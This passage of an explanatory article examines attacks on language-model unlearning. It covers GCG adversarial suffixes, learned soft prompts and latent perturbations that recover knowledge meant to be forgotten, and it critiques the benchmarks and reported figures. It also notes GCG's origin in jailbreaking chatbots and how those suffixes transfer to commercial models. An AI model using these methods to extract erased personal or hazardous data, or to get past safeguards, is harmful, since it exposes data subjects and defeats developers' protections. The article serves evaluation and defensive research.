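# Training Language Models to Forget Under Attack from Learned Prompts

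## What is unlearning, and what does it mean to attack it with a learned prompt?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The models here are large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In the process, they also learn home addresses, passages of novels and laboratory know-how. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace much of the interest in unlearning to law in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to demand erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would solve the problem, but it costs far too much for models of this size. Researchers instead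 fine-tune the finished model, training it briefly in a way that should remove the chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. Unlearning succeeds if the changed model behaves like one trained only on the retain set. That second model also serves as a reference for deciding whether an attack has recovered anything. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question has in a sense forgotten perfectly but is useless, so a method has to be judged on what it keeps as well as what it removes.

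Since nobody can afford the retraining, methods minimise a substitute. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, write the usual one as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a question, y is its answer, and D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse at producing the forgotten answers. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model keeps its behaviour elsewhere, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts. Most methods set ℓ_r to either the ordinary prediction loss on retain examples or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of the original model. Methods differ most in their choice of ℓ_f.

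### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x), where π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after question x. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. Written as something to minimise, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The problem is that a logarithm has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by as much as reducing it from certainty to one in a thousand, so training keeps suppressing answers that the model already almost never gives. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability drops quickly towards zero and its output turns to gibberish. In one of their runs, which aimed to remove 1% of a dataset of invented authors, gradient ascent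 came closest to the reference model at the sixth update and then got drastically worse. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern for predicting when to stop.

Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a training method that learns from pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. NPO drops the preferred half and treats each forgotten answer as dispreferred:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

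π_0 is the original model, frozen before unlearning starts, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so W = 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. If β = 1 and an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, then W = 0.02/1.01 ≈ 0.02, and that example barely changes the weights. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO drifts only with the logarithm of the step count. The proof does not cover language models, but their experiments on invented authors suggest the same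 pattern.

Yuan and colleagues write the NPO formula with a leading minus sign and with prediction losses in place of probabilities. Their version also lowers the answer's probability, but it is a different function and has no lower bound. Ren and colleagues and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) both give the original form, so the difference is probably a notation error.

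Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the vectors that each layer computes. One part of its loss pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, and the other keeps those on ordinary text close to the original model's. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set up this form of loss in *The WMDP Benchmark* to unlearn hazardous knowledge.

### A model that fails one question and answers another

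All of these losses are computed on particular texts. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of an answer after the question in the forget set, and whether the effect spreads to other ways of asking depends on how the network generalises. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling fails when a user asks who wrote Harry Potter, but gives the right name when asked who created the magical world that contains Diagon Alley and the Forbidden Forest.

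Ren and colleagues distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge, such as gradient ascent and NPO, from methods intended only to suppress its expression, such as RMU. However, they report growing evidence that many removal methods behave like suppression. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey covering work up to mid-2026. They conclude that no gradient-based family they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

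### The benchmarks and their score

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, introduced the field's most popular example of unlearning, which is making a model forget J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. When asked for Harry's two best friends, their model answered Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger before unlearning, and a talking cat and a dragon afterwards.

Text about Harry Potter is all over the web, so it is hard to know how a model that had never seen it would behave. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning a model on question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts exist nowhere else, it is easy to make a reference model by fine-tuning only on the remaining authors.

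Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) returned to real knowledge in *RWKU*, which tests whether a model can forget 200 famous people. An unlearning method gets only the model and the person's name, with no forget set, so the model first has to write its own texts about the person. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the forgotten people and 11,379 about neighbour knowledge, which is closely related facts that the model should retain. For example, a model that forgets Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film.

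*MUSE* (2024) tests how well models forget news articles or a series of books, and scores the result in six ways. GPT-4 wrote some of its questions, with instructions to make them answerable only from the given excerpt. WMDP, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. These questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing its most sensitive parts.

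WMDP can be scored by counting correct choices, but RWKU and TOFU score free-text answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that reappear in the same order in the model's answer, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference answer is "Stephen King wrote The Shining". If the model replies "Agatha Christie wrote The Shining", the longest match is "wrote The Shining", and the score is 3/5, or 60%. If it replies "The Shining is by Stephen King", only two words can match in order, so the correct answer gets a lower score, 40%. This is less of a problem when the reference is short, such as a bare name, and averaging over thousands of questions smooths some of it out, but a difference of a few points in ROUGE-L recall does not show that a fact has come back.

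Jin and colleagues tried rejection tuning, which trains the model to reply that it does not know the answer, on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model. Recall fell from 76.4% to 13.4% on direct questions, but only from 85.9% to 72.7% on Wikipedia sentences with a blank to fill, so most of the knowledge could still be recovered by asking in a different format. They also designed nine kinds of attack question, had GPT-4 write the questions, and checked them by hand. A reverse query, for example, describes the person and asks for the name. Other kinds assign the model a role or switch to French, German or Spanish. After gradient ascent, recall was 31.6% on direct questions and 46.7% on the attack questions. After NPO it was 21.0% and 24.8%, so NPO looks fairly robust to these attacks.

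A fixed list of attacks includes only those its writers thought of, and it is the same for every model. This is why attackers learn the prompt instead of writing it by hand.

### Learned prompts and who can use them

An attack of this kind is an optimisation problem. Take a question x about the forgotten subject and the forgotten answer y, and let A be the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker looks for

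$$\min_{a\in A}\; -\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid a(x)\big)$$

where a(x) is the question after the change. This is the same quantity that gradient ascent pushed up, and the attacker pushes it back down without touching the weights. (Fine-tuning the model on a few related documents can also restore what unlearning took away, but that changes the model, not the prompt.) The formula needs y, the very answer the attacker is after. A researcher who is testing an unlearned model has it. An outsider usually doesn't, and would have to learn an attack on facts already in hand and hope that it works on others.

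Attacker families differ in what the attacker may change. A fluent rewrite changes the wording but still reads as an ordinary question. It can be as simple as a translation. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter identified him correctly when asked in Russian. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that the attacker finds by search and appends to the question. For a soft prompt, the attacker skips text and directly optimises vectors like those a language model first turns each token into. These vectors need not match any word. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), an unlearned model named Harry's best friends as Sarah and Tom, but under a soft prompt it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. A latent perturbation is a vector that the attacker adds to the activations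 at some layer, usually with a limit κ on its length, called the perturbation budget.

The families also differ in what the attacker must have, and finding an attack can take more access than using it.

| Attacker family | What the attacker changes | Access needed to find the attack | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewrites | Wording of the question | Chat only | Chat only |
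| Adversarial suffixes | Tokens after the question | A copy of the original model, or the unlearned weights | Chat only |
| Soft prompts | Input vectors | Unlearned weights | Unlearned weights |
| Latent perturbations | Activations at a layer | Unlearned weights | Unlearned weights |

At the middle level of access, the attacker has a copy of the original model. This is an ordinary situation, because whenever a company unlearns something from a model whose weights are already public, anyone can get the original. Yuan and colleagues ran their suffix search on both the original model and the unlearned one, and the suffixes found on the original worked nearly as well.

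Shankar and colleagues use the standard categories from computer security: black-box attackers can only send queries, gray-box attackers also know something about the model's structure, and white-box attackers have the weights. They class soft prompts as gray-box attacks, which seems to understate the access these attacks need. Knowing the architecture does not let anyone feed vectors into a chat window, and optimising the vectors takes gradients from a model's weights. When people can reach a model only through a chat service, soft prompts and latent perturbations are mostly useful to the developer, who has the weights and wants to find out what information remains in the model. When the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can use both methods as attacks.

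Giving the attacker more freedom also makes a successful attack harder to interpret. An attacker who can set input vectors at will may be able to force an answer out of a model that never contained it, in which case success reflects the strength of the attack rather than knowledge left in the model. Running the same attack on a reference model that never learned the material can check for this. Such models are scarce for Harry Potter, and *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) settled on ICLM-7B, whose pretraining did not include the books, as its standard for how well each method forgets.

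Developers can use these attackers in training. During unlearning, they search for an attack, update the model to withstand it, and repeat. They nearly always have to pick one family of attacks to train against, and compute is a major factor in the choice. Yuan and colleagues picked latent perturbations because vectors are much easier to optimise than text. They argued that any adversarial question, whatever its wording, ends up disturbing the activations, so a model that withstands disturbances should withstand the questions too. This is plausible, but their training disturbs one layer by a limited amount, and nothing guarantees that a strange suffix or a clever rewrite stays within that limit. The attacks that are easy for developers to simulate may not be the ones users can run. This leaves open whether a model trained against one family can withstand another.

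## How does a search find a suffix that brings forgotten answers back?

Text is hard to optimise because it comes in whole tokens, which an attacker can't adjust slightly in a helpful direction as they could a vector. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed the standard solution, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used it to make chatbots comply with requests that they normally refuse. Yuan and colleagues applied the same search to unlearned models.

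### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The attacker leaves the question x alone and chooses the tokens q that come after it. If the forgotten answer y has H tokens, the loss of a suffix is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{H} \pi_\theta\big(y_i \mid x, q, y_{<i}\big)$$

where y_{<i} stands for the answer tokens before the i-th. Take a question about the collection of novellas that marked Stephen King's departure from horror, to which the answer is *Different Seasons*. Suppose an unlearned model gives "Different" a 1% chance of coming first, and "Seasons" a 50% chance once "Different" is there. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.5%, and the loss is −ln 0.005 ≈ 5.3. A suffix that lifts the first chance to 40% lifts the whole answer to 20% and lowers the loss to about 1.6.

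An attacker can't try every suffix. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^102 suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing a single token in one suffix can be done in 2.56 million ways, and the attacker has to run the model to score each one.

GCG uses the gradient to cut this number down. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list of 128,000 numbers with a one in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. The loss is a smooth function of these numbers, so a single backward pass gives its gradient for every vocabulary token at every position of the suffix. Write g_j for the gradient at position j, and g_j[v] for its entry for token v. Swapping the current token q_j for v should change the loss by about

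$$\mathcal{L}(q_{j\to v}) - \mathcal{L}(q) \approx g_j[v] - g_j[q_j]$$

The second term is the same for every candidate at that position, so the search ranks candidates by g_j[v] and keeps the k with the most negative values.

This estimate is poor because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a swap replaces a whole token. The search therefore has to check its shortlist, as *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains. It draws B swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix, and keeps the suffix with the lowest true loss. Then it repeats the process with a new gradient. With 20 positions and 256 candidates at each, the shortlist holds 5,120 swaps, and the usual B of 512 tests a tenth of them per round. The gradient need not be exact, since it only has to produce a decent shortlist.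 *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a prediction that takes less compute and still tests the swaps in the same way.

Two details of the procedure matter more than they seem to. First, in GCG, the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, the best of the B candidates replaces the current suffix even if that candidate is worse, so the search can move on from a suffix that no single swap improves. Second, GCG considers swaps at all positions at once, while AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could force a model to output a given string word for word, GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25.

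Nearly all of the search's computation goes into testing candidates. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), a study of reconstructing a prompt from a model's output, a GCG search with 700 rounds and 700 candidates per round ran the model about 490,700 times.

### One suffix for many questions

A suffix that works for a single question isn't much use to someone who doesn't know the answer. Zou and colleagues therefore search for one suffix that lowers the sum of the losses over many questions. They clip each question's gradient to length 1 before adding the gradients up, which keeps any one question from dominating the shortlist. They also found that it works better to start with one question and add the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones. The search has to run the model on every candidate suffix for every question, so 100 rounds of 512 candidates would take 51,200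 runs per question.

Yuan and colleagues also optimise one suffix over several questions, but their target is the answer itself. Zou and colleagues target an opening phrase in which the chatbot agrees to help, and leave the rest of the reply to the model. They decided against targeting a full reply because it prescribes a single correct output and suits only one question. Yuan and colleagues can't do the same because a forgotten fact has no such neutral opening.

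### The Dynamic Unlearning Attack

Yuan and colleagues call their version the Dynamic Unlearning Attack (DUA). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used NPO to produce ten unlearned models, each meant to forget a different famous person from RWKU. They then varied what was available to the attacker.

The search can run on either the unlearned model, which the attacker will eventually question, or the original model from before unlearning. The questions used to learn the suffix also vary. In the easiest case for the attacker, the search uses the test questions themselves. In the next, it uses other questions about the forgotten person, written by GPT-4, and the test questions stay hidden. In the hardest, it uses no questions about that person. For this case, Yuan and colleagues made five more unlearned models, each with its own forgotten person, and searched for a suffix on questions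 about those five people. Here, even the search on unlearned models runs on different models from the ones under attack.

For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each test question by hand-made rules, with no search. Of RWKU's nine types of rewrite, they used the one they considered most effective, which puts a remark before the question. For example, before asking about the lead actor in *Enter the Dragon*, the user says they have just watched the film and loved it.

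Yuan and colleagues plot average ROUGE-L recall against the number of search steps, from 0 to 100, and give a number only for the largest gain.

| Questions used in the search | Search on the unlearned model | Search on the original model |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions | The strongest attack, with a gain of up to 15.25 points over no attack | Nearly as strong |
| Other questions about the same person | Weaker, but better than GPT-4's rewrites | Somewhat stronger than the search on the unlearned model |
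| Questions about other people | Weaker, but better than GPT-4's rewrites | Nearly the same as the search on the unlearned model |

Searched suffixes outperform GPT-4's rewrites, but the comparison favors the suffixes because each one comes from up to 100 rounds of trial and error, while each rewritten question gets one attempt. A fairer test would let GPT-4 write many versions and keep whichever worked best on the training questions.

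The small differences in the table are also unreliable. RWKU has about 66 questions per person across all its question types, so ten people give a few hundred questions at most. With that many questions, a gain of 15 points is unlikely to be noise, but a gap of a point or two between two curves could easily be.

### What the 55.2% figure means

In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues write that unlearned knowledge "can be recovered in 55.2% of the questions", even by an attacker without the unlearned model's parameters. In their introduction, they give the figure as 54%. They did not measure whether the attack brings back more than half of everything the models had forgotten, which is what the wording literally implies.

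Their chart shows average recall, so 55.2% is almost certainly the average recall under attack and not a count of questions. More importantly, the unlearned models already scored well above zero without any attack. Yuan and colleagues report that NPO brought recall on direct questions down from 70.3% to 39.0%. The figures from the attack experiment point to a similar starting score. If no setting gained more than 15.25 points, then the score without an attack was at least

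$$55.2 - 15.25 = 39.95$$

The vertical axis of the chart in Yuan and colleagues' paper ends at 58%, which also gives an upper limit on the unlearned models' score before the attack, 58 − 15.25 = 42.75%. The models therefore scored between 40% and 43% before the attack, and the suffixes behind the headline figure added roughly 12 to 15 points.

The 15.25 is better read as percentage points. A relative increase is conceivable, because Yuan and colleagues use relative percentages elsewhere, but the score without an attack would then have to be about 48% or more, which is hard to reconcile with the 39.0% in their results.

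Suppose that every answer is either fully right or fully wrong. Out of 100 questions, the original model answers about 70 correctly, the unlearned model about 40, and the unlearned model with a suffix about 55. The attack has restored about 15 of the 30 answers that unlearning took away, which is a serious weakness in a method that is supposed to remove knowledge. But the unlearned model could already give about 40 of the 55 correct answers without the attack.

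In the RWKU experiments of Jin and colleagues, NPO reduced recall on direct questions to 21.0% in a LLaMA 3 model of the same size. The models that Yuan and colleagues attacked had forgotten much less before the attack, perhaps because different people were chosen as targets for forgetting or because the training run was milder. It is not known whether suffixes would restore as much in a more thoroughly unlearned model.

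A survey by Ren and colleagues repeats the headline figure without its baseline, reporting that GCG suffixes can recover 54% of the forgotten knowledge "despite having no access to model parameters". The quoted phrase is also misleading, because the search needs the parameters of the original model.

### Why suffixes found on the original model still work

An attacker who has the original model has little reason to attack the unlearned one, since the original will still give the forgotten answers if asked. The realistic danger is a company that trains a public model on private records and later unlearns some of them. An outsider can download the public model, but that model was never trained on the records. Yuan and colleagues did not test this case. The nearest evidence is from jailbreaking, where Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones,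 with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. They suspect that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If that is right, transfer depends on how closely two models are related.

The unlearned model is a lightly modified copy of the original. Yuan and colleagues trained for one epoch, a single pass through the forget data, and NPO's updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely. Most of the original's processing should therefore survive, including its response to a strange string of tokens. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the transfer, but this is the simplest explanation and probably accounts for most of it.

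More specifically, a suffix may work by restoring the model's focus on key tokens in the prompt. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from certain key tokens. Its recovery method, FocusOnKey, only emphasises those tokens in the prompt, and it recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as an evaluation that samples the model's answers at random. If unlearning mostly moves the focus, a suffix that strengthens the original model's focus on the right tokens would also help undo the shift in the unlearned copy. Nobody has checked whether DUA's suffixes strengthen this focus.

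The original model may even be the better place to search. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) suggests that a model with manipulated internal representations is likely to give the search uninformative gradients. That would fit the original model's slight lead when the search used other questions about the same person. However, the argument concerns RMU-style methods, which deliberately scramble activations, and NPO's loss has no term that does this. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gets around the gradient problem with a strengthened search that looks for a prefix that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's.

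When a model already answers most of the questions correctly, the search may be learning, in part, a style of answer. In all three examples that Yuan and colleagues print, the original model replies with a full sentence or a long phrase, while the unlearned model under attack gives only the bare answer, such as a name or a place. If the search's target is a bare name, any suffix that makes the model skip the preamble scores better, even if the model would have given the right name anyway. NPO trained the unlearned models against prose that the original had written about each person, so a one-word reply may also be less like what they learned to avoid. Three examples can't establish this, but it would be easy to test by replacing the suffix with a plain request for an answer in as few words as possible. If recall rises by a similar amount, the suffix works mostly by changing the format of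 the answer.

### When the search already contains the answers

The largest gains came from searching on the test questions, but these gains are the weakest evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. In that setting, the attacker minimises a loss that includes the correct answer to every test question. The search can lower this loss and raise measured recall either by finding tokens that prompt the model to recall the fact or by finding tokens that steer it towards the words of the answer.

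GCG can easily steer a model this way. The strings in the 88-out-of-100 result above averaged 16 tokens, and the model was not recalling them, because Zou and colleagues had fixed them in advance. A place name is shorter, at only a few tokens. One of the printed DUA examples asks where Stephen King's family settled when he was 11, and the answer under attack is Durham, Maine. The suffix that produced it ends in the letters "Dur". This may be a coincidence, and Yuan and colleagues don't say which setting the example comes from, but it shows how a suffix could contain part of an answer without looking like a hint. The same suffix also brought back *Different Seasons*, and neither word of that title appears in it, so leakage would not explain both answers.

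*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that tests of unlearning should inject as little information as possible through the prompt or changes to the weights. Searching for a suffix on the test questions breaks this rule.

Hiding the test questions removes much of the problem, but not all. GPT-4's questions about Stephen King probably share some answers with RWKU's, because only so many facts about him are famous. A suffix that steers the model towards those answers would then score well on RWKU's questions without having been fitted to them. Still, the setting with hidden test questions is the closest to a real attack, in which somebody knows a few facts about a person and wants the rest.

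Suffixes learned on questions about other people give the cleanest evidence, because the loss used to learn them contains no facts about the forgotten person. Apart from lucky guesses, any correct answer must come from the model. Yuan and colleagues found that these suffixes still beat GPT-4's rewritten questions, so some knowledge survived NPO and a suffix could reach it. It is harder to tell how much survived, because they give no number for this setting in their text and the formatting effect could account for part of the gain.

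A search that is given the answers is more informative when it fails. If 100 rounds of optimisation towards the correct answer cannot make a model produce it, an outsider with less information is unlikely to do better with the same kind of search. This makes the setting a reasonable stress test for developers, and Yuan and colleagues use it on their own adversarially trained models. But a failure is only convincing if the search is thorough. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes a recovery test with 500 GCG steps per suffix, aimed at the first 8 tokens of the answer. To save compute, it covers only the five questions with the shortest answers. Short answers are the easiest to force out of any model, so success on them is little evidence that the model still knows them, and five questions are too few to make a failure convincing.

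A control would make a successful search easier to interpret. There is no reference model for famous people, but a researcher could run the same search with a false answer as its target, for instance Boston instead of Durham. If the search produces Boston just as easily, its success with Durham is not evidence that the model remembered the answer.

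## When a soft prompt produces a forgotten answer, was the answer still in the model?

A suffix search can steer a model towards an answer it no longer contains. Soft prompts make this much easier because the attacker sets the embeddings, the vectors that normally represent input tokens, directly instead of choosing among real tokens. In the Llama models discussed here, the attacker can change all 4,096 numbers in each embedding.

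### Learning the vectors

Leo Schwinn and colleagues describe the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats*, and as far as they knew, nobody had tried adversarial inputs on unlearned models before. They keep the question as it is and place one, five or 20 extra vectors after it. These vectors start out as the embeddings of exclamation marks, and each step then changes all of them at once:

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x\,\|\,e^{t}),\,y)\big)$$

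In this formula, e^t is the extra vectors after t steps, x is the question's embeddings, and ‖ means placing one after the other. F gives the model's predictions, and the loss 𝓛 is low when they assign a high probability to the target text y. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each number in the vectors would lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each number moves by α = 0.001 per step. Schwinn and colleagues tried four other kinds of step and found this one the most stable. They set no limit on the size of the vectors, but in 100 steps no number can move by more than 0.1.

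An attacker can adjust a soft prompt by tiny amounts, and so can follow the gradient directly, without the shortlist and trial runs that GCG needs. For one question, 100 steps take 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while 100 rounds of GCG take about 51,200 runs of the model.

An attacker can't type the learned vectors into a chat window, so they need the model's weights both to find the vectors and to use them. Replacing each vector with the embedding of the nearest real token would change the model's input and usually make the attack fail.

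An individual attack learns separate vectors for each question. A universal attack learns one set for all N questions, each of which has its own target:

$$\min_{e}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i\,\|\,e),\,y_i\big)$$

The attacker can then try the same vectors on questions that played no part in learning them.

### Recalling an answer and injecting one

The update rule works for any target text y, and the choice of y largely determines what a successful attack means. If the attacker uses the forgotten answer itself, the search adjusts thousands of numbers until the model outputs that answer. The attacker can also use an opening phrase that leads up to the answer without containing it.

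A soft prompt can help the model recall information that is still in its weights, or the attacker can inject the information through the prompt's learned vectors. The output looks the same in both cases.

In their unlearning experiments, Schwinn and colleagues used opening phrases as targets. For TOFU, the target was always "Sure, the answer is". For each Harry Potter question, they used GPT-4 to write an affirmative opening that did not give away the answer, and they checked these openings by hand. They then generated 100 more tokens after the question, the soft prompt and the opening phrase.

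Ren and colleagues describe the method differently in their survey, writing that the attack minimises the loss on the correct response. Such an attack could inject answers, but their description does not match the targets in the unlearning experiments.

### Fifty-five questions about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues attacked the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, and a reply counted as correct if it contained the right keyword. One question asked for the name of Hagrid's giant spider. Without an attack, the unlearned model placed Hagrid in a series by another author and called the spider Sprinkles. Under attack, its reply rambled before giving the right name, Aragog.

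They argue that a model which has truly forgotten something should not reveal it even after many attempts, and they appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the idea that a system's security should not depend on obscurity. Their measure therefore counts a question as answered if any of the replies to it is correct:

$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the correct answer to question } i \text{ appears in any reply}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

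They call this the cumulative success rate. They checked the model's reply after each of an attack's 100 optimisation steps, so every question got 100 tries.

In some runs they also read out answers from the model's intermediate layers. Normally only the last layer's activations are converted into a prediction, but applying the same conversion to earlier layers shows which token each would predict. This model has 32 layers, so reading all of them at every step gives up to 3,200 replies per question. None of the correct answers came from the first 16 layers.

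| Model and method | Replies per question | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% (19 of 55) |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% (2 of 55) |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling, no soft prompt | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, individual soft prompts, last layer | 100 | 20.0% (11 of 55) |
| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt, last layer | 100 | 25.5% (14 of 55) |
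| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt, all layers | Up to 3,200 | 30.9% (17 of 55) |
| Same attack on questions held out from learning | Up to 3,200 | 28.6% (12 of 42) |
| Unlearned model, soft prompts plus sampling | Not stated | 38.2% (21 of 55) |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages, except for 27.8%, which doesn't match a whole number of questions out of 55 (15 questions would be 27.3%). For each kind of soft prompt, the table gives the result for the best of the three lengths.

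Schwinn and colleagues describe the best attack's 30.9% as close to the original model's 34.5%. The comparison favors the attack, because the original model got one try per question and the attack got up to 3,200. If the original model gives the right answer to a question in 5% of samples, it will probably get the question wrong in a single try, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples is right is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Its cumulative score could therefore be far above 34.5%. If it were 80%, for example, the attack would have recovered less than 40% of what the original model can produce.

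The same problem appears in the bottom row of the table, where the unlearned model, tested with soft prompts and sampling combined, answered 21 questions correctly, two more than the original. Unlearning presumably taught the model nothing about Harry Potter, so the extra tries probably explain the difference. We can't tell how much knowledge survived until the original model gets the same number of tries.

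Repeated sampling alone can find answers that a single try misses. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, drawing each token at random from the ten most likely. On average, only 3.6% of the samples were correct, the same as the model's score with a single try, but the 100 samples included a correct answer to 27.8% of the questions. If each sample had a 3.6% chance of being correct on every question, 100 samples would have found about 97% of the answers, so the successes must have come from a limited group of questions that the model answered correctly fairly often.

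With 100 tries each, sampling did slightly better than the universal soft prompt, at 27.8% against 25.5%. The difference is one question, and the researchers picked the best of five temperatures using the same questions. At the other temperatures, sampling scored between 7.3% and 23.6%. The soft prompt had a better success rate per try, 9.7% once it had triggered the opening phrase. This matters to a real attacker, who does not know which of 100 replies is correct. For a developer, though, the experiment suggests that asking repeatedly, which requires no optimisation, found about as much forgotten knowledge as optimising the input. Ren and colleagues argue more generally that tests based only on a model's single most likely reply can understate what it retains.

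The results on held-out questions are encouraging for the attack. Schwinn and colleagues learned one vector on a quarter of the questions (13) and tested it on the other 42. It scored 28.6%, almost the same as the 30.9% on the questions used for learning. When they used half the questions for learning, the best score on the rest dropped to 17.9%, or 5 of 28. They take this to mean that fewer training questions help, but with so few test questions the gap could easily be chance.

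Longer soft prompts recovered fewer answers. On held-out questions, with answers read only from the last layer, one vector recovered ten answers, five vectors recovered four, and 20 vectors recovered three. Schwinn and colleagues think the longer prompts overfit to the opening phrase. This pattern fits the model recalling the answers, since a longer prompt can store more information and should have recovered more if it were supplying them.

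It is harder to tell how much the vectors contributed beyond the opening phrase. Schwinn and colleagues start the model's reply with this phrase, and a model given the beginning of a confident sentence about Harry's godfather may complete it correctly without any soft prompt. They do not report a run with the opening phrase alone, though such a run would take little effort.

### Invented authors and a weaker measure

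For TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the invented authors and then unlearned two of them, or 1% of the data. They used gradient ascent in one run and gradient difference in another. Gradient difference adds an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. They based their TOFU score on ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a reply shares with the reference answer, regardless of order.

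| Unlearning method | Plain question | Individual soft prompts | Universal soft prompts | Universal, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.48–0.52 |

The score is cumulative over all replies to a question. Schwinn and colleagues write that they take the minimum over the replies, but they probably mean the maximum, since a minimum can't rise with more tries.

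These gains are weaker evidence than the Harry Potter results. If the reference answer is "Her father worked as a baker" and the model replies "Her father worked as a pilot", the model has forgotten the fact, but its reply still shares five of six words with the reference. An unlearned model that produces muddled text will score low. An attack that gets it to write a normal sentence on the right topic will raise the score even if every fact in the sentence is wrong, and taking the best of 100 replies raises it further. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether aiming for an affirmative opening makes the model make up more of its answers.

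This matters less for the Harry Potter questions, because a correct reply has to contain a specific name, and hardly anyone would guess "Aragog". For TOFU, a researcher could settle this by using the same phrase to attack the benchmark's reference model, which never saw the two forgotten authors. If that model also scored around 0.5, the attack would be restoring sentence structure rather than facts. Schwinn and colleagues did not run this comparison.

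### Eliciting answers from a model that never learned them

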